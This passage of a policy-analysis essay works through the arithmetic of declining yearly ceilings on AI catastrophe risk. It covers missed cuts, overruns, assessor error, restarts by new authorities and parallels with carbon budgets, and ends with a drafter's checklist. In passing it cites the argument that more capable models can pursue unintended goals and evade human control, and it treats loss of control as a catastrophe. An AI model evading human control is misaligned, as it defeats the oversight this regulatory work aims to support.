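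The forecasts and the lifetime total cover partly different events because they define catastrophe differently. A disaster that killed 10 percent of humanity might be recoverable, while a permanent loss of control might kill fewer people. Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025, participants judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years.

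The speed of AI progress also makes a large difference, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If progress is slow, the median expert expects a 0.08 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, those chances rise to 1 and 10 percent. The risk under rapid progress would therefore use up the lifetime total by the end of 2030, and even under slow progress it would reach twice the total by 2100.

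### If danger rises before it falls

The AI models' forecasts imply a hazard that rises and then falls. The forecast chance of catastrophe in the first 12 months is 0.01 percent, or about 100 millionths, and the average hazard is highest in 2031–2050. This supports the objection that both schedules, which lower the ceiling from the first year, are loosest while AI systems are relatively weak and may be very tight by the time the danger peaks. If the peak came in year 15, the ceiling would be 229 millionths under G and 163 millionths under P.

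The rule is partly meant to keep the ceiling tight when danger peaks, so that developers have to hold back systems they cannot yet operate safely. Raising the ceiling because the danger is high would defeat this purpose.

But the objection is right that both schedules may waste much of their early allowance. If the hazard in year 1 is 100 millionths, 900 of the permitted 1,000 go unused, and neither schedule as written carries them over to later years. A drafter who expects the hazard to peak later could start with a lower ceiling and hold it level for a while. For example, a ceiling of 300 millionths for 20 years, followed by cuts of 7 percent a year, also adds up to 0.01. This ceiling is above P's from year 9 and above G's from year 13, and in year 20 it is more than twice as high as either.

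The drawback is an opening ceiling 70 percent lower than that of G or P, which would be a serious constraint if the dangerous transition came early. The choice between G and P also depends on when the transition comes, because G's ceiling is higher than P's only until year 24. The AI models' forecasts suggest that the hazard will peak before then, but the hazard they imply for 2031–2050 adds up to 0.057, nearly six times the lifetime total, so no schedule with that total could allow it.

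## What a missed year costs

At some point, the hazard will probably go a year without falling as it should. Safety research may stall, developers may release a more dangerous kind of system, or lawmakers may postpone a cut. A frozen year is one in which the ceiling, or the actual risk, stays at last year's level.

The effect of a frozen year depends on what people do next. They can return to the original path the following year, let the schedule run a year late, or keep the lifetime total by making faster cuts from then on. The calculations assume that the hazard equals the ceiling in every remaining year.

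### Returning to the original path

If year 2 repeats the hazard of year 1 and year 3 meets its original ceiling, the overrun is only the missed cut. That is 0.0001 under schedule G, or 1 percent of the lifetime total, and 0.00018 under schedule P, or 1.8 percent.

The difficult part is the next cut, because it has to cover two years at once. Under G it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, whenever the frozen year occurs. Under P, a freeze after year t requires a cut of

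1 − (t + 8)(t + 9)/((t + 10)(t + 11))

Under the power-law schedule (P), the double cut that follows a missed year is 32 percent after year 1, 19 percent after year 10 and 9.6 percent after year 30. From year 29 on, it is smaller than the ordinary cut under the geometric schedule (G).

Returning to the schedule is much harder after several years without a cut. If the hazard stays at 0.001 from year 1 to year 6, the overrun is 0.0013 under G and 0.0020 under P, and the cut needed in year 7 is 47 percent under G and 62.5 percent under P. Developers who have failed to make a 10 percent cut five years in a row are unlikely to make either of these larger ones.

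### Letting the schedule slide

The easiest response to a missed year is to run the rest of the schedule a year late. The ceilings become c_1, c_1, c_2, c_3 and so on, and each later cut stays the same size. The lifetime total grows by the repeated ceiling, here c_1, whatever the shape of the schedule.

If the schedule slips by a year after year 1, the lifetime total rises from 0.010 to 0.011 under both G and P. A slip after year 10 adds 0.00039 under G and 0.00026 under P. A slip after year 50 adds 5.7 millionths under G and 26 millionths under P, whose ceiling is higher by then.

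Most of the added risk comes after the frozen year. When G slides after year 1, only 0.0001 of the extra 0.001 occurs in year 2. The other 0.0009 accumulates afterward because every later year has a higher ceiling than planned. Officials can still avoid nine-tenths of the added risk if they return to the original path a year later.

A law also has to specify which cut comes after the frozen year. Under P, the cut due after year 1 is 18 percent and the cut due after year 2 is 17 percent. If the law delays the whole schedule by a year, the 18 percent cut comes next. But if the law lists its percentages by calendar year, developers skip the 18 percent cut and make the 17 percent cut next. Every later ceiling is then 11/9 of its original value, and the lifetime total rises to 0.012. Under P, skipping a cut always adds exactly twice the repeated ceiling to the lifetime total. Under G, both rules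 give the same ceilings because all the cuts are equal.

### Keeping the total by cutting faster

To keep the lifetime total, later generations have to accept lower ceilings. For a geometric schedule, the new rate of decline follows from the remaining budget. After year t, that budget is c_t × q/(1 − q), and the frozen year uses c_t of it. The new ceilings, which shrink by a factor q' each year, have to add up to what is left:

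q/(1 − q) − 1 = q'/(1 − q')

Adding 1 to both sides gives q/(1 − q) = 1/(1 − q'), so

q' = 2 − 1/q

For schedule G, q' is 2 − 1/0.9, or about 0.889. The yearly cut rises permanently from 10 to 11.1 percent, and the halving time falls from 6.6 to 5.9 years.

The burden of a missed year looks small, but the people who miss the cut bear little of it. If the freeze comes in year 2, the new ceilings are above the original ones through year 10 and below them from year 11 on. The new ceiling is 39 percent lower than the original by year 50 and 67 percent lower by year 100.

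### Years of cover

The years of cover, B_t/c_t, measure a schedule's room for such delays. G always has 9 years of cover. Under P, the remaining budget after year t is 9H/(t + 9), and dividing it by c_t = 9H/((t + 8)(t + 9)) gives t + 8. P therefore has 9 years after year 1, 18 after year 10 and 58 after year 50.

A frozen year uses up one year of cover. In a geometric schedule, the yearly cut is 1/(years of cover + 1), so each frozen year raises G's cut, from 1/10 to 1/9, then to 1/8, and so on. The years between freezes don't restore the lost cover, because the ceiling and the remaining budget shrink by the same proportion. If people freeze the ceiling once a decade and cut faster each time to keep the same total, the yearly cut reaches 50 percent after the eighth freeze. The ninth freeze uses up the remaining budget, so the ceiling has to be zero from then on.

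Under P, every year that goes to plan adds a year of cover. Even with one frozen year per decade, P ends the decade with eight more years of cover than it started with. To keep both the total and the schedule's shape after a freeze, the next cut has to be 2 / (years of cover + 2). After a freeze in year 2, that is 20 percent instead of the 17 percent originally due then. The new ceilings fall below the original ones in year 11, as they do under G, but are never more than 20 percent lower.

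The table compares the three responses. The amounts added by sliding are in millionths, so 1,000 means 0.001.

| Frozen year comes after | Return, next cut: G | Return, next cut: P | Slide, added to total: G | Slide, added to total: P | Same total, next cut: G | Same total, next cut: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 19% | 32% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11.1% | 20% |
| Year 10 | 19% | 19% | 387 | 263 | 11.1% | 10.5% |
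| Year 30 | 19% | 9.6% | 47 | 61 | 11.1% | 5.1% |
| Year 50 | 19% | 6.5% | 5.7 | 26 | 11.1% | 3.4% |

A missed year early on is harder to make up under the power-law schedule (P) than under the geometric one (G). A late miss is much easier to make up under P, partly because more of its total is left for later, so one more year at the current ceiling uses a smaller share of what remains. After year 50, that share is 1/58 under P and 1/9 under G.

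The years of cover also show when developers can no longer meet the original total. Suppose they can cut the hazard by at most 20 percent a year. Under G, they can make up for up to five frozen years at any stage, since five frozen years raise the required annual cut to 20 percent. Under P, they can make up for up to one frozen year after year 1, ten after year 10 and fifty after year 50.

### Schedules with almost no cover

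A short halving time leaves very little room for delay. The table uses the same formulas for other geometric schedules.

| Halving time | Yearly cut | Years of cover | Yearly cut after one frozen year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 years | 29.3% | 2.4 | 41.4% |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 6.7 | 14.9% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 13.9 | 7.2% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 28.4 | 3.5% |

With a halving time of one year, freezing the ceiling for a single year uses up the rest of the lifetime total. Year 1 uses 0.005, a frozen year 2 uses another 0.005, and the ceiling has to be zero from year 3 on. A freeze in year 20 also uses up whatever is left, although the extra risk is tiny by then.

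A power law with exponent 2 and no offset has even less room for a missed year at the start. Its first year uses 61 percent of the lifetime total, and the remainder would last only 0.64 years at the same ceiling. If year 2 repeats that ceiling, the cumulative hazard reaches 0.0122, which exceeds the lifetime total of 0.01, and later reductions can't reverse this. After year 10, the remainder would last 9.5 years at that year's ceiling, so the schedule is this fragile only in the first few years.

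### When every cut falls short

A persistent shortfall reverses the comparison. If developers achieve only half of every planned percentage cut, and nobody adjusts the later cuts to compensate, the hazard under G falls by 5 percent a year instead of 10. The lifetime total is then 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, which is still finite but twice the planned 0.01.

Under P, the cut after year t becomes 1/(t + 10) instead of 2/(t + 10). Starting from 0.001, the hazard in year t is then

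0.01/(t + 9)

If developers achieve a share f of every planned cut, the lifetime total of the geometric schedule, G, rises from H to H/f. The total of the power-law schedule, P, rises from H to H/(2f − 1) if f is above one half, and is infinite otherwise. When f is exactly one half, P becomes a hyperbolic schedule.

| Share of each planned cut achieved | Total under G | Total under P |
|---|---|---|
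| 100% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 90% | 0.0111 | 0.0125 |
| 75% | 0.0133 | 0.0200 |
| 60% | 0.0167 | 0.0500 |
| 50% | 0.0200 | no limit |
| 25% | 0.0400 | no limit |

If every year's cut falls short, the geometric schedule is more robust, because any constant percentage cut, however small, gives a finite total. The power-law schedule's planned cuts shrink roughly as 2/t, and the total is finite only if they stay above roughly 1/t. Its small later cuts make a single missed year easy to repair, but they leave little margin if every year falls short.

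P's infinite total takes a long time to matter. With every cut halved, the cumulative hazard passes 0.01 in year 14 under G and in year 17 under P, because P's early cuts are larger even after halving. P's cumulative hazard overtakes G's in year 52. After a century, it is 0.0244 under P and 0.0199 under G. After a thousand years, it is 0.047 under P and 0.020 under G, which makes the chance of catastrophe 4.6 percent and 2.0 percent respectively. People choosing between the schedules for the next fifty years could reasonably give the infinite total little weight, although it means that P no longer offers any long-run protection.

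The result also depends on the assumption that developers always achieve the same share of the planned cut. If they can manage only 1 percent when the schedule requires 2 percent, something other than the size of the cut must be holding them back. If they can instead cut the hazard by up to 5 percent every year, whatever the schedule requires, they never catch up under G, and the total is 0.02. Under P they exceed the ceiling for most of a century but meet it again in year 94, and the total is 0.0207. A fixed limit on the pace of safety work therefore raises the total by about the same amount under both schedules.

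If the hazard falls only every second year, the effect on the totals depends on whether the missed cuts are postponed or skipped. If each cut is the next one on the original list, every ceiling applies for two years and both totals exactly double. P's total becomes infinite only if the law skips the missed cuts and moves on to the smaller ones due later. Lawmakers can draft the law to prevent this, even if they can't speed up safety research.

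### Delay under a fixed carbon budget

Climate scientists use almost the same arithmetic. Peak warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount emitted, so a temperature limit implies a fixed budget for all future emissions.

The technical report *Global climate goals for temperature, concentrations, emissions and cumulative emissions* divides the remaining carbon budget by current annual emissions and calls the result the "quota time scale", the carbon version of years of cover. For an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, it puts the remaining budget at 458 billion tonnes of carbon from 2011. Emissions in 2010 were 9.7 billion tonnes, so the time scale was 47 years.

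A steady decline starting immediately would have needed cuts of about 2 percent a year to stay within that budget. The report's paths need cuts of about 5 percent a year because emissions were still growing and the paths reverse that growth gradually. An AI rule could also require steeper cuts if the hazard is rising when the rule takes effect.

The report describes delay as "buy now, pay later". Its plotted paths begin cutting emissions at different dates but use the same budget, and they all pass through nearly the same point about 35 years after the earliest start. Paths that start later have higher emissions until that point and must have lower emissions after it. The catch-up paths for G and P after a freeze in year 2 have a similar crossing point, between years 10 and 11.

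In *The Closing Door of Climate Targets*, the climate scientist Thomas Stocker (2013) calculates how the required emissions cuts grow with delay. Keeping warming from carbon dioxide below 2°C would take cuts of almost 3.2 percent a year starting in 2020, or more than twice that starting in 2032. Without any cuts, the target would become impossible after 2044. If economies cannot sustain cuts of more than 5 percent a year, it becomes unreachable after 2027. The dates are illustrative, but the 17-year difference shows that a target can be out of reach long before its budget is gone.

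In a later version of the calculation, *Implications of Climate Science for Negotiators* (Stocker, 2015) finds that emissions cuts of 4.4 percent a year would meet the 2°C target if they began immediately, but that the required rate would be more than 25 percent if they began 15 years later. A steady decline of 4.4 percent a year corresponds to about 23 years of cover, meaning that the remaining budget would last about 23 years at current emissions. If emissions stayed level for 15 years, nearly 8 years of cover would remain, and the required rate would be 13 percent. But Stocker assumes that emissions grow by 2 percent a year during the delay, which uses the budget faster and raises the level from which the decline has to begin. That leaves fewer than 4 years of cover, which is why the required rate exceeds 25 percent.

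The frozen-year calculations for AI likewise assume that the hazard stays level. If it doubled in the missed year, G's nine years of cover would fall to 3.5, because that year would use two of the nine units left and the remaining seven would be used at two a year. The yearly cut would then have to rise from 10 to 22 percent. The hazard could rise like this while AI is advancing quickly because, as Gan argues, more capable models are more likely to pursue unintended goals and can more easily evade human control.

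Stocker also calculates that if countries delay emissions cuts and never cut faster to compensate, the temperature target they can achieve with the same effort rises by about 0.4°C per decade. That is several times faster than the warming observed in recent decades, so observed warming understates the effect of a delay.

The carbon budget for the stricter 1.5°C target is nearly exhausted. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining amount at 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and this year's emissions at 43.3 billion. Total emissions rose slightly in 2026. At this year's rate the budget would last 3.5 years, so a geometric path would have to cut emissions by about 22 percent every year to stay within it.

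### Where the carbon analogy fails

Carbon dioxide from a year that missed its emissions target stays in the atmosphere and keeps the planet warmer, but an AI risk that people have survived leaves nothing comparable behind. A regulator at the start of year 3 could therefore argue for ignoring the overrun in year 2 and counting only future risk.

This is a good argument against harsh catch-up cuts, but a poor one for sliding. If year 2 was frozen under G and the world survived, the cumulative hazard still to come is 0.009 if the schedule slides, 0.0081 if developers return to the original path and 0.008 if they keep the lifetime total. Returning to the original path therefore gives the survivors nearly all the available protection. Cutting the further 0.0001 mainly keeps the rule credible, because if surviving a year canceled its overrun, developers could exceed the ceiling every year without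 ever having to make up for it.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air can, in principle, reverse a carbon overrun, although the Global Carbon Project finds that novel removal methods currently offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year. AI risk has no equivalent, because a year's hazard cannot fall below zero. Lower hazard in later years can bring the lifetime total back to its limit, but it can't help anyone if the catastrophe happens in the missed year.

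The most serious difference between a carbon budget and a lifetime limit on AI risk is in measurement. Scientists can count emissions every year, but they keep revising the size of the budget. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, yet the estimated budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C remained at 130 billion tonnes. A reassessment of how much humans had warmed the planet offset most of the year's emissions. The lifetime total for AI risk is known exactly because people chose it, but nobody can directly measure how much of it was used in a given year.

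A year in which risk exceeds the ceiling usually passes without a catastrophe, so a safe year provides almost no evidence that the ceiling was met. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that last year's hazard was 0.001, as the ceiling required, or 0.01. The chance of a year without catastrophe is 99.9 percent in the first case and 99.0 percent in the second, so after a safe year the assessor should still put the probability of the higher hazard at 49.8 percent. Near misses and safety tests may provide better evidence.

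Gan compares six rules for pacing an AI company and lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one. Five of them require observing how the company uses its computing power or which model it uses for research. The sixth, a risk ceiling, depends on third parties' assessments of the hazard itself, so a developer could miss a scheduled cut in risk without the developer or anyone else noticing.

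One missed year can become several before assessors discover the problem. Suppose official ceilings fall on schedule, but assessors learn at the end of year 5 that the actual hazard has been 0.001 all along. Half the lifetime total of 0.01 has been used, and the rest would last only five more years at the current hazard. To stay within the total, developers would have to cut the hazard by 17 percent a year on a geometric path, or by 29 percent in the next year on a path shaped like P. If assessors had found the problem at the end of year 2, those cuts would have been 11 and 20 percent.

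## Writing, revising and checking the rule

A law can list a ceiling for every future year, or it can define each ceiling as a fraction of the remaining budget. A list is easy to read, but if the hazard is 0.002 in a year with a ceiling of 0.001, the later ceilings stay the same and the lifetime total rises by 0.001. A rule based on the remaining budget lowers the later ceilings, which keeps the total at H.

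### Ceilings as a share of the remaining budget

At the start of year t the remaining budget is B_(t−1), and the ceiling for the year is a fraction f_t of it:

c_t = f_t × B_(t−1)

The fraction is always 1/10 for schedule G. For schedule P it is 1/(t + 9) in year t, which falls to 1/20 by year 11 and 1/60 by year 51.

If each ceiling is a fraction below 1 of the remaining budget, the ceilings can't add up to more than H. This condition also guards against choosing a hyperbolic schedule by mistake, since its ceilings would eventually exceed the remaining budget.

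Statisticians use both forms to divide an error allowance over a series of tests. *Online multiple testing with super-uniformity reward* (2021) describes the list form. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) treats the allowance as wealth, so no test may use more than is left. It also describes "alpha-death", when the allowances become too small for the tests to detect anything. A declining risk ceiling could similarly become so low that no developer can show that a system complies.

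### Repaying an overrun

The rule corrects itself only if officials subtract each year's estimated hazard from the budget when that hazard exceeds the ceiling. If year 1 uses 0.002, twice its ceiling, the remaining budget is 0.008 instead of 0.009. Every later ceiling is a set fraction of what remains, so all of them fall by a ninth. The ceiling for year 2 becomes 0.0008 under G and 0.00073 under P.

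In general, using twice a year's ceiling lowers all later ceilings by a fraction equal to 1 divided by the years of cover. The table shows this reduction and how long it takes to make up half the overrun.

| Year that used twice its ceiling | Later ceilings fall by: G | Later ceilings fall by: P | Half repaid after: G | Half repaid after: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.6 years | 10 years |
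| Year 10 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 6.6 years | 19 years |
| Year 50 | 11.1% | 1.7% | 6.6 years | 59 years |

P's smaller reductions are easier to meet, but they last much longer. Most of the people who make up for an overrun from year 50 would not have been adults when it happened.

The first cut after a miss can still be steep. If year 2 repeats year 1's hazard of 0.001, the ceiling for year 3 is 0.0008 under G and 0.00067 under P, so developers who have just missed a cut must then cut the hazard by 20 percent under G or 33 percent under P. Later cuts return to their usual size. A drafter who wants a gentler recovery under G can raise the fraction from a tenth to a ninth after a year without a cut, which makes up for the miss gradually through cuts of 11.1 percent in every later year.

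The law also needs a provision for an overrun that exhausts the remaining budget. Under G, that takes a hazard of ten times the ceiling in any year, while under P it takes ten times the ceiling in year 1 and 59 times in year 50. After such an overrun, the ceiling is zero, and lawmakers should decide in advance whether to shut systems down or openly adopt a larger total.

### Unused allowance

Drafters must also decide what happens to the unused allowance when the hazard is below the ceiling. If officials subtract only the estimated hazard from the budget, the unused allowance stays in the budget and raises later ceilings. Suppose the hazard is 100 millionths a year for the first ten years. The ceiling for year 11 would then be 900 millionths under G instead of 349, and 450 under P instead of 237. This would help if the danger from AI rises before it falls, because developers could use the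 early allowance later, when they needed it.

Carrying unused allowance forward rewards underestimates, because a low estimate both hides an overrun and raises every later ceiling. It is safer to subtract the ceiling or the estimated hazard, whichever is larger, from the remaining lifetime total. Carrying allowance forward makes sense only once assessors have earned considerable trust.

### Overruns that nobody notices

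This works only if someone notices the overrun and estimates its size. The AI Futures Project points out that an existing third-party assessment by METR, an evaluation organization, contains no quantitative risk estimates, which a risk ceiling would require. The group also expects companies to press assessors to call their systems safe. A government could abuse the process too, because it is hard to prove that an assessor's judgment was biased.

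Overlooking a fixed hazard does much more damage than underestimating the hazard by a constant factor. If assessors always report half the true hazard and developers stay at the ceiling, the true lifetime total is 0.02, twice the limit but still finite. If assessors instead overlook a fixed hazard of 50 millionths a year, the true total is infinite. The overlooked hazard adds only 0.005 in the first century, so the error could go undetected for a long time.

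One protection is a safety margin. *CENTRY* proves that its regulator can keep an AI system within its risk budgets, with a chosen probability and over a limited period, if the estimated chances of a breach are accurate to within a known error. The regulator has to subtract that error from the chance it would otherwise permit. If estimates under a declining schedule had an error of 50 millionths a year, the highest permitted estimate would be the ceiling minus 50 millionths. The ceiling is below 50 millionths from year 30 under G and from year 34 under P, so even an estimate of zero would then fail. Assessors therefore have to reduce the error as the ceiling falls.

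When assessors disagree, the choice between median and mean can determine whether the estimated hazard is within the ceiling. Suppose nine assessors estimate a hazard of 0.0005 and a tenth estimates 0.01. The median is 0.0005, which is below the first-year ceiling of 0.001, but the mean is 0.00145, which exceeds it. If the assessors are equally credible, the mean is the right figure to subtract, because at such low levels the overall chance of catastrophe is almost exactly the average of the possible hazards.

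Another approach is to replace estimates with proof where possible. Scrivens recommends that self-improving systems accept only changes that a verifier can prove safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the verifier accepted 35 percent of the safe changes and no unsafe ones. That guarantee was unconditional only for sets of up to 17,408 adjustable parameters, and it depended on extra conditions for the full set of 147,456. Proving that a frontier system will not cause a catastrophe would be far harder.

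### When a new authority restarts the clock

A new government or agency may inherit the remaining budget but count its own first year as year 1. This doesn't change the ceilings under schedule G, because each year's ceiling is a tenth of the remaining budget.

Under schedule P, a restart raises the ceiling. After ten years, 47.4 percent of the original total remains. The planned ceiling for year 11 is a twentieth of that, or 2.4 percent of the original total. A restart makes it a tenth, or 4.7 percent, which is 80 percent higher than the ceiling for year 10. The restarted ceilings stay above the original schedule through year 23. From year 24 on they are below it, eventually by more than half, which offsets the earlier increase and keeps the lifetime total the same.

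Repeated restarts use up the reserve that P was meant to keep:

| P restarts | Share of the total left after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Never | 8.3% |
| Every 50 years | 2.3% |
| Every 25 years | 0.5% |
| Every 10 years | 0.06% |
| Every 4 years | 0.01% |
| Every year | 0.003% |

With a restart every year, the fraction is always a tenth and P becomes schedule G.

### Why successors want to restart it

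The economist Robert Strotz explains the temptation to restart a plan in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He considers a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time, giving less weight to later dates. Later, the person divides what remains again, using the same weights but counting from the new date. Strotz asks when the new plan will match the old one if nothing unexpected has happened.

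They always match only if the weights fall by a constant percentage. After τ years, a date that was t years away is only t − τ years away, so its weight changes. The relative weights of future dates stay the same only if every weight grows by the same factor as the dates approach. Only exponential weights, k^t, have this property. Strotz calls this the "harmony case".

The same reasoning applies to the risk budget. Suppose again that benefits are logarithmic, so that each year's share is proportional to its weight. If the authority's weights have the shape of P, it initially wants the ceiling in year 12 to be 90.5 percent of the ceiling in year 11. Ten years later, those are the next two years, and the authority wants 81.8 percent because it now counts the same weights from the new date. If its weights have the shape of G, it wants 90 percent both times.

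Strotz describes two ways to handle this conflict. In precommitment, people bind their future selves or arrange a penalty for deviating. In consistent planning, they choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz concludes that such a plan has the same form as one made by discounting at a constant rate.

If the horizon is long, consistent planning with P's weights leads to schedule G. Each later authority will take a fixed fraction of the risk budget it inherits, so the current one only has to weigh its own year against all later years together. P's weights give the current year a tenth of the total. An authority that prefers P but cannot bind its successors should therefore expect about the same result as if it had adopted G.

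Strotz's result applies when weights depend on how far away a date is. Weights can also depend on the calendar date itself, as when someone looks forward to champagne on a birthday, and those weights do not shift as the date approaches. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, compares time measured by a calendar with time measured by a stopwatch that restarts at each decision. People who don't discount at a constant rate can still keep to their plans if they measure time by the calendar.

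Halevy asked economics students to choose between an earlier payment and a slightly larger one a week later, and repeated the question four or five weeks afterward. More than half were consistent over time, and about a quarter of those students had preferences that did not fit constant discounting. Some people evidently keep to such plans, although choices about payments of $10 or $100 are weak evidence of how legislatures behave over decades.

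Groups may find it harder than individuals to keep to a plan. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that a group whose members discount at different constant rates can do so if the influence of its impatient members declines over time. In their example, twins share an inheritance equally. Ten years later the impatient twin has spent most of hers, and a planner who ignores the past divides the remaining money equally again, which most people would consider unfair to the thrifty twin.

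Restarting P has a similar effect on the committee whose averaged proposals produce it. After ten years, the average proposed cut, weighted by what remains of each proposal, has fallen from 10 to 5 percent. A restart gives the members who wanted steep cuts their original influence back. Yet Millner and Heal expect restarts when decisions pass between generations. In their example of a country with a large oil deposit, each generation decides how much to extract by weighing the views of people alive at the time.

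### Limiting restarts and other revisions

Drafters can make P harder to restart by tying it to the calendar. If 2027 is year 1, t + 9 is the calendar year minus 2017. The law can then set each year's ceiling at the remaining budget divided by that number, which is 10 in 2027 and 20 in 2037. Officials would not need to know which year of the schedule they were in, and a new authority would have to amend the law to restart the schedule.

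Restarting Schedule G does not alter it, but changing its fraction does. An authority that took a fifth of the remaining budget each year for four years would leave 41 percent of what it inherited, instead of 66 percent.

The worst kind of restart also resets the total. If every decade began with a fresh lifetime budget of 0.01, the cumulative hazard over a century would be 0.065 under G and 0.053 under P, and would keep growing without limit. Changing H should therefore require a much harder procedure than changing how the remaining budget is divided.

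Some revisions are reasonable, and Strotz thinks uncertainty about the future is the main reason people don't bind themselves more often. The AI Futures Project, for instance, would relax its threshold if China accelerated. Under a remaining-budget rule, an authority could raise the current ceiling by borrowing from later years, and the law could require it to publish the lower ceilings that result for those years. A useful test for any revision is whether the original drafters would have agreed to it had they known the new facts, which would rule out revisions made only because time has passed.

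### A mixed schedule

The remaining-budget form also makes the two kinds of schedule easy to combine. Suppose a law follows P for ten years and then sets each ceiling at 5 percent of the remaining budget. The first ten years allot 52.6 percent of the total. The later ceilings form a geometric series that sums to the other 47.4 percent, so the lifetime total is unchanged.

P's fraction in year 11 is also 5 percent, so the ceiling does not jump at the switch. However, the required cut drops from 10 percent after year 10 to 5 percent after year 11. This is because P's yearly cut is always twice the fraction it takes in the following year, while a geometric schedule's cut equals its fraction. Keeping the cut at 10 percent would require a fraction of 10 percent, which would double the ceiling at the switch, as happens after a restart.

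| Year | P: ceiling (millionths) | Mixed: ceiling (millionths) | P: next cut | Mixed: next cut | P: total left | Mixed: total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 263 | 263 | 10% | 10% | 47% | 47% |
| 11 | 237 | 237 | 9.5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
| 20 | 111 | 149 | 6.7% | 5% | 31% | 28% |
| 30 | 61 | 89 | 5% | 5% | 23% | 17% |
| 50 | 26 | 32 | 3.3% | 5% | 15% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 1.8% | 5% | 8.3% | 0.5% |

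The mixed schedule allows more risk than P from year 12 until about year 60 and less after that. At the end of the first century, its reserve is less than half of P's but still far larger than G's 0.003 percent.

In return, it is less vulnerable to a persistent shortfall. If developers achieved only half of every planned cut from the start, its total would be 0.027, whereas P's would be infinite. Restarting the clock after year 10 would also have no effect unless the new authority returned to the first phase.

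### Choosing between the schedules

The table lists the facts that should influence the choice.

| What drafters expect or want | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work keeps cutting the hazard by a similar percentage | G | The required cut is the same every year |
| Progress is fast at first and then slows | P | The required cut falls from 18% to 2% over 90 years |
| New authorities often restart the rule | G | Its fraction does not depend on the date |
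| Every cut may fall short for decades | G | The total stays finite |
| A few isolated misses, mostly late | P | One late miss uses little of what remains |
| A reserve for dangers a century away | P | It keeps 8.3% of the total, against 0.003% |

These considerations can conflict. For example, progress might slow in a country where each new government rewrites the rule. P would suit the slower progress but probably wouldn't last through the changes of government. A slower geometric schedule may then be the best compromise. If each year uses 5 percent of the remaining budget, the ceiling has to fall by only 5 percent a year, and 0.6 percent of the total is left after a century. The drawback is an opening ceiling of 0.0005, half that of G or P.

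The pace of safety work is the hardest of these facts to establish. Gan argues that a guarantee has to hold at every level of research productivity that the regulator can't rule out, so the lowest plausible level matters more than the most likely one. By that standard, a drafter who expects cuts of 10 percent a year but can't rule out 5 percent should not rely on G.

Better evidence about productivity is also worth paying for. In Gan's scenario, if the regulator keeps both a risk ceiling and a deadline for development but can establish only the minimum productivity its policy requires, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The loss would fall to 4.1 percent if the regulator could establish the productivity Gan assumes.

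Neither schedule can be enforced if assessors cannot yet quantify the hazard. The AI Futures Project would start with simpler measures, such as a temporary pause or limits on how companies use their computing power, and introduce a risk threshold once assessors are ready.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. **The total and its unit.** Check whether H is a cumulative hazard or a probability, whether the ceilings are annual or monthly, and whether they cover all companies together. Three companies with a lifetime total of 0.01 each have a combined total of 0.03. The rule must also define the catastrophe. The AI Futures Project notes that a loss of control could count from the moment a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data center, or only after more than a billion deaths. It prefers early thresholds, because governments may be unable to act by the time a late one is crossed.

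2. **The quantity held equal.** A claim that one schedule is stricter early on needs a stated basis, such as the same lifetime total and the same first-year ceiling.

3. **The exponent.** If the rule gives a power-law formula for the ceilings, compare the ceilings for years 1,000 and 2,000. The later one should be well below half the earlier one. It is 25 percent under P and 50 percent under the hyperbolic schedule 0.009/(t + 8), whose total is infinite.

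4. **The infinite tail.** The ceilings up to any year and the budget left for all later years must add up to H. For P after 100 years, they are 0.00917 and 0.00083.

5. **The treatment of misses.** The rule should state who estimates the hazard, whether later evidence can change the estimate for a past year, what happens to unused allowance and what developers must do when they cannot meet the ceiling. In Gan's version of a ceiling, a lab that reaches it slows development just enough to comply and moves the freed computing power to safety research.

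6. **Who may restart the clock.** Find out who can change the start date, the fraction and the lifetime total, and by what procedure. Then recalculate the schedule with a restart every four years. If the reserve that justified choosing P disappears, the rule needs either a stronger commitment to its start date or a geometric schedule.
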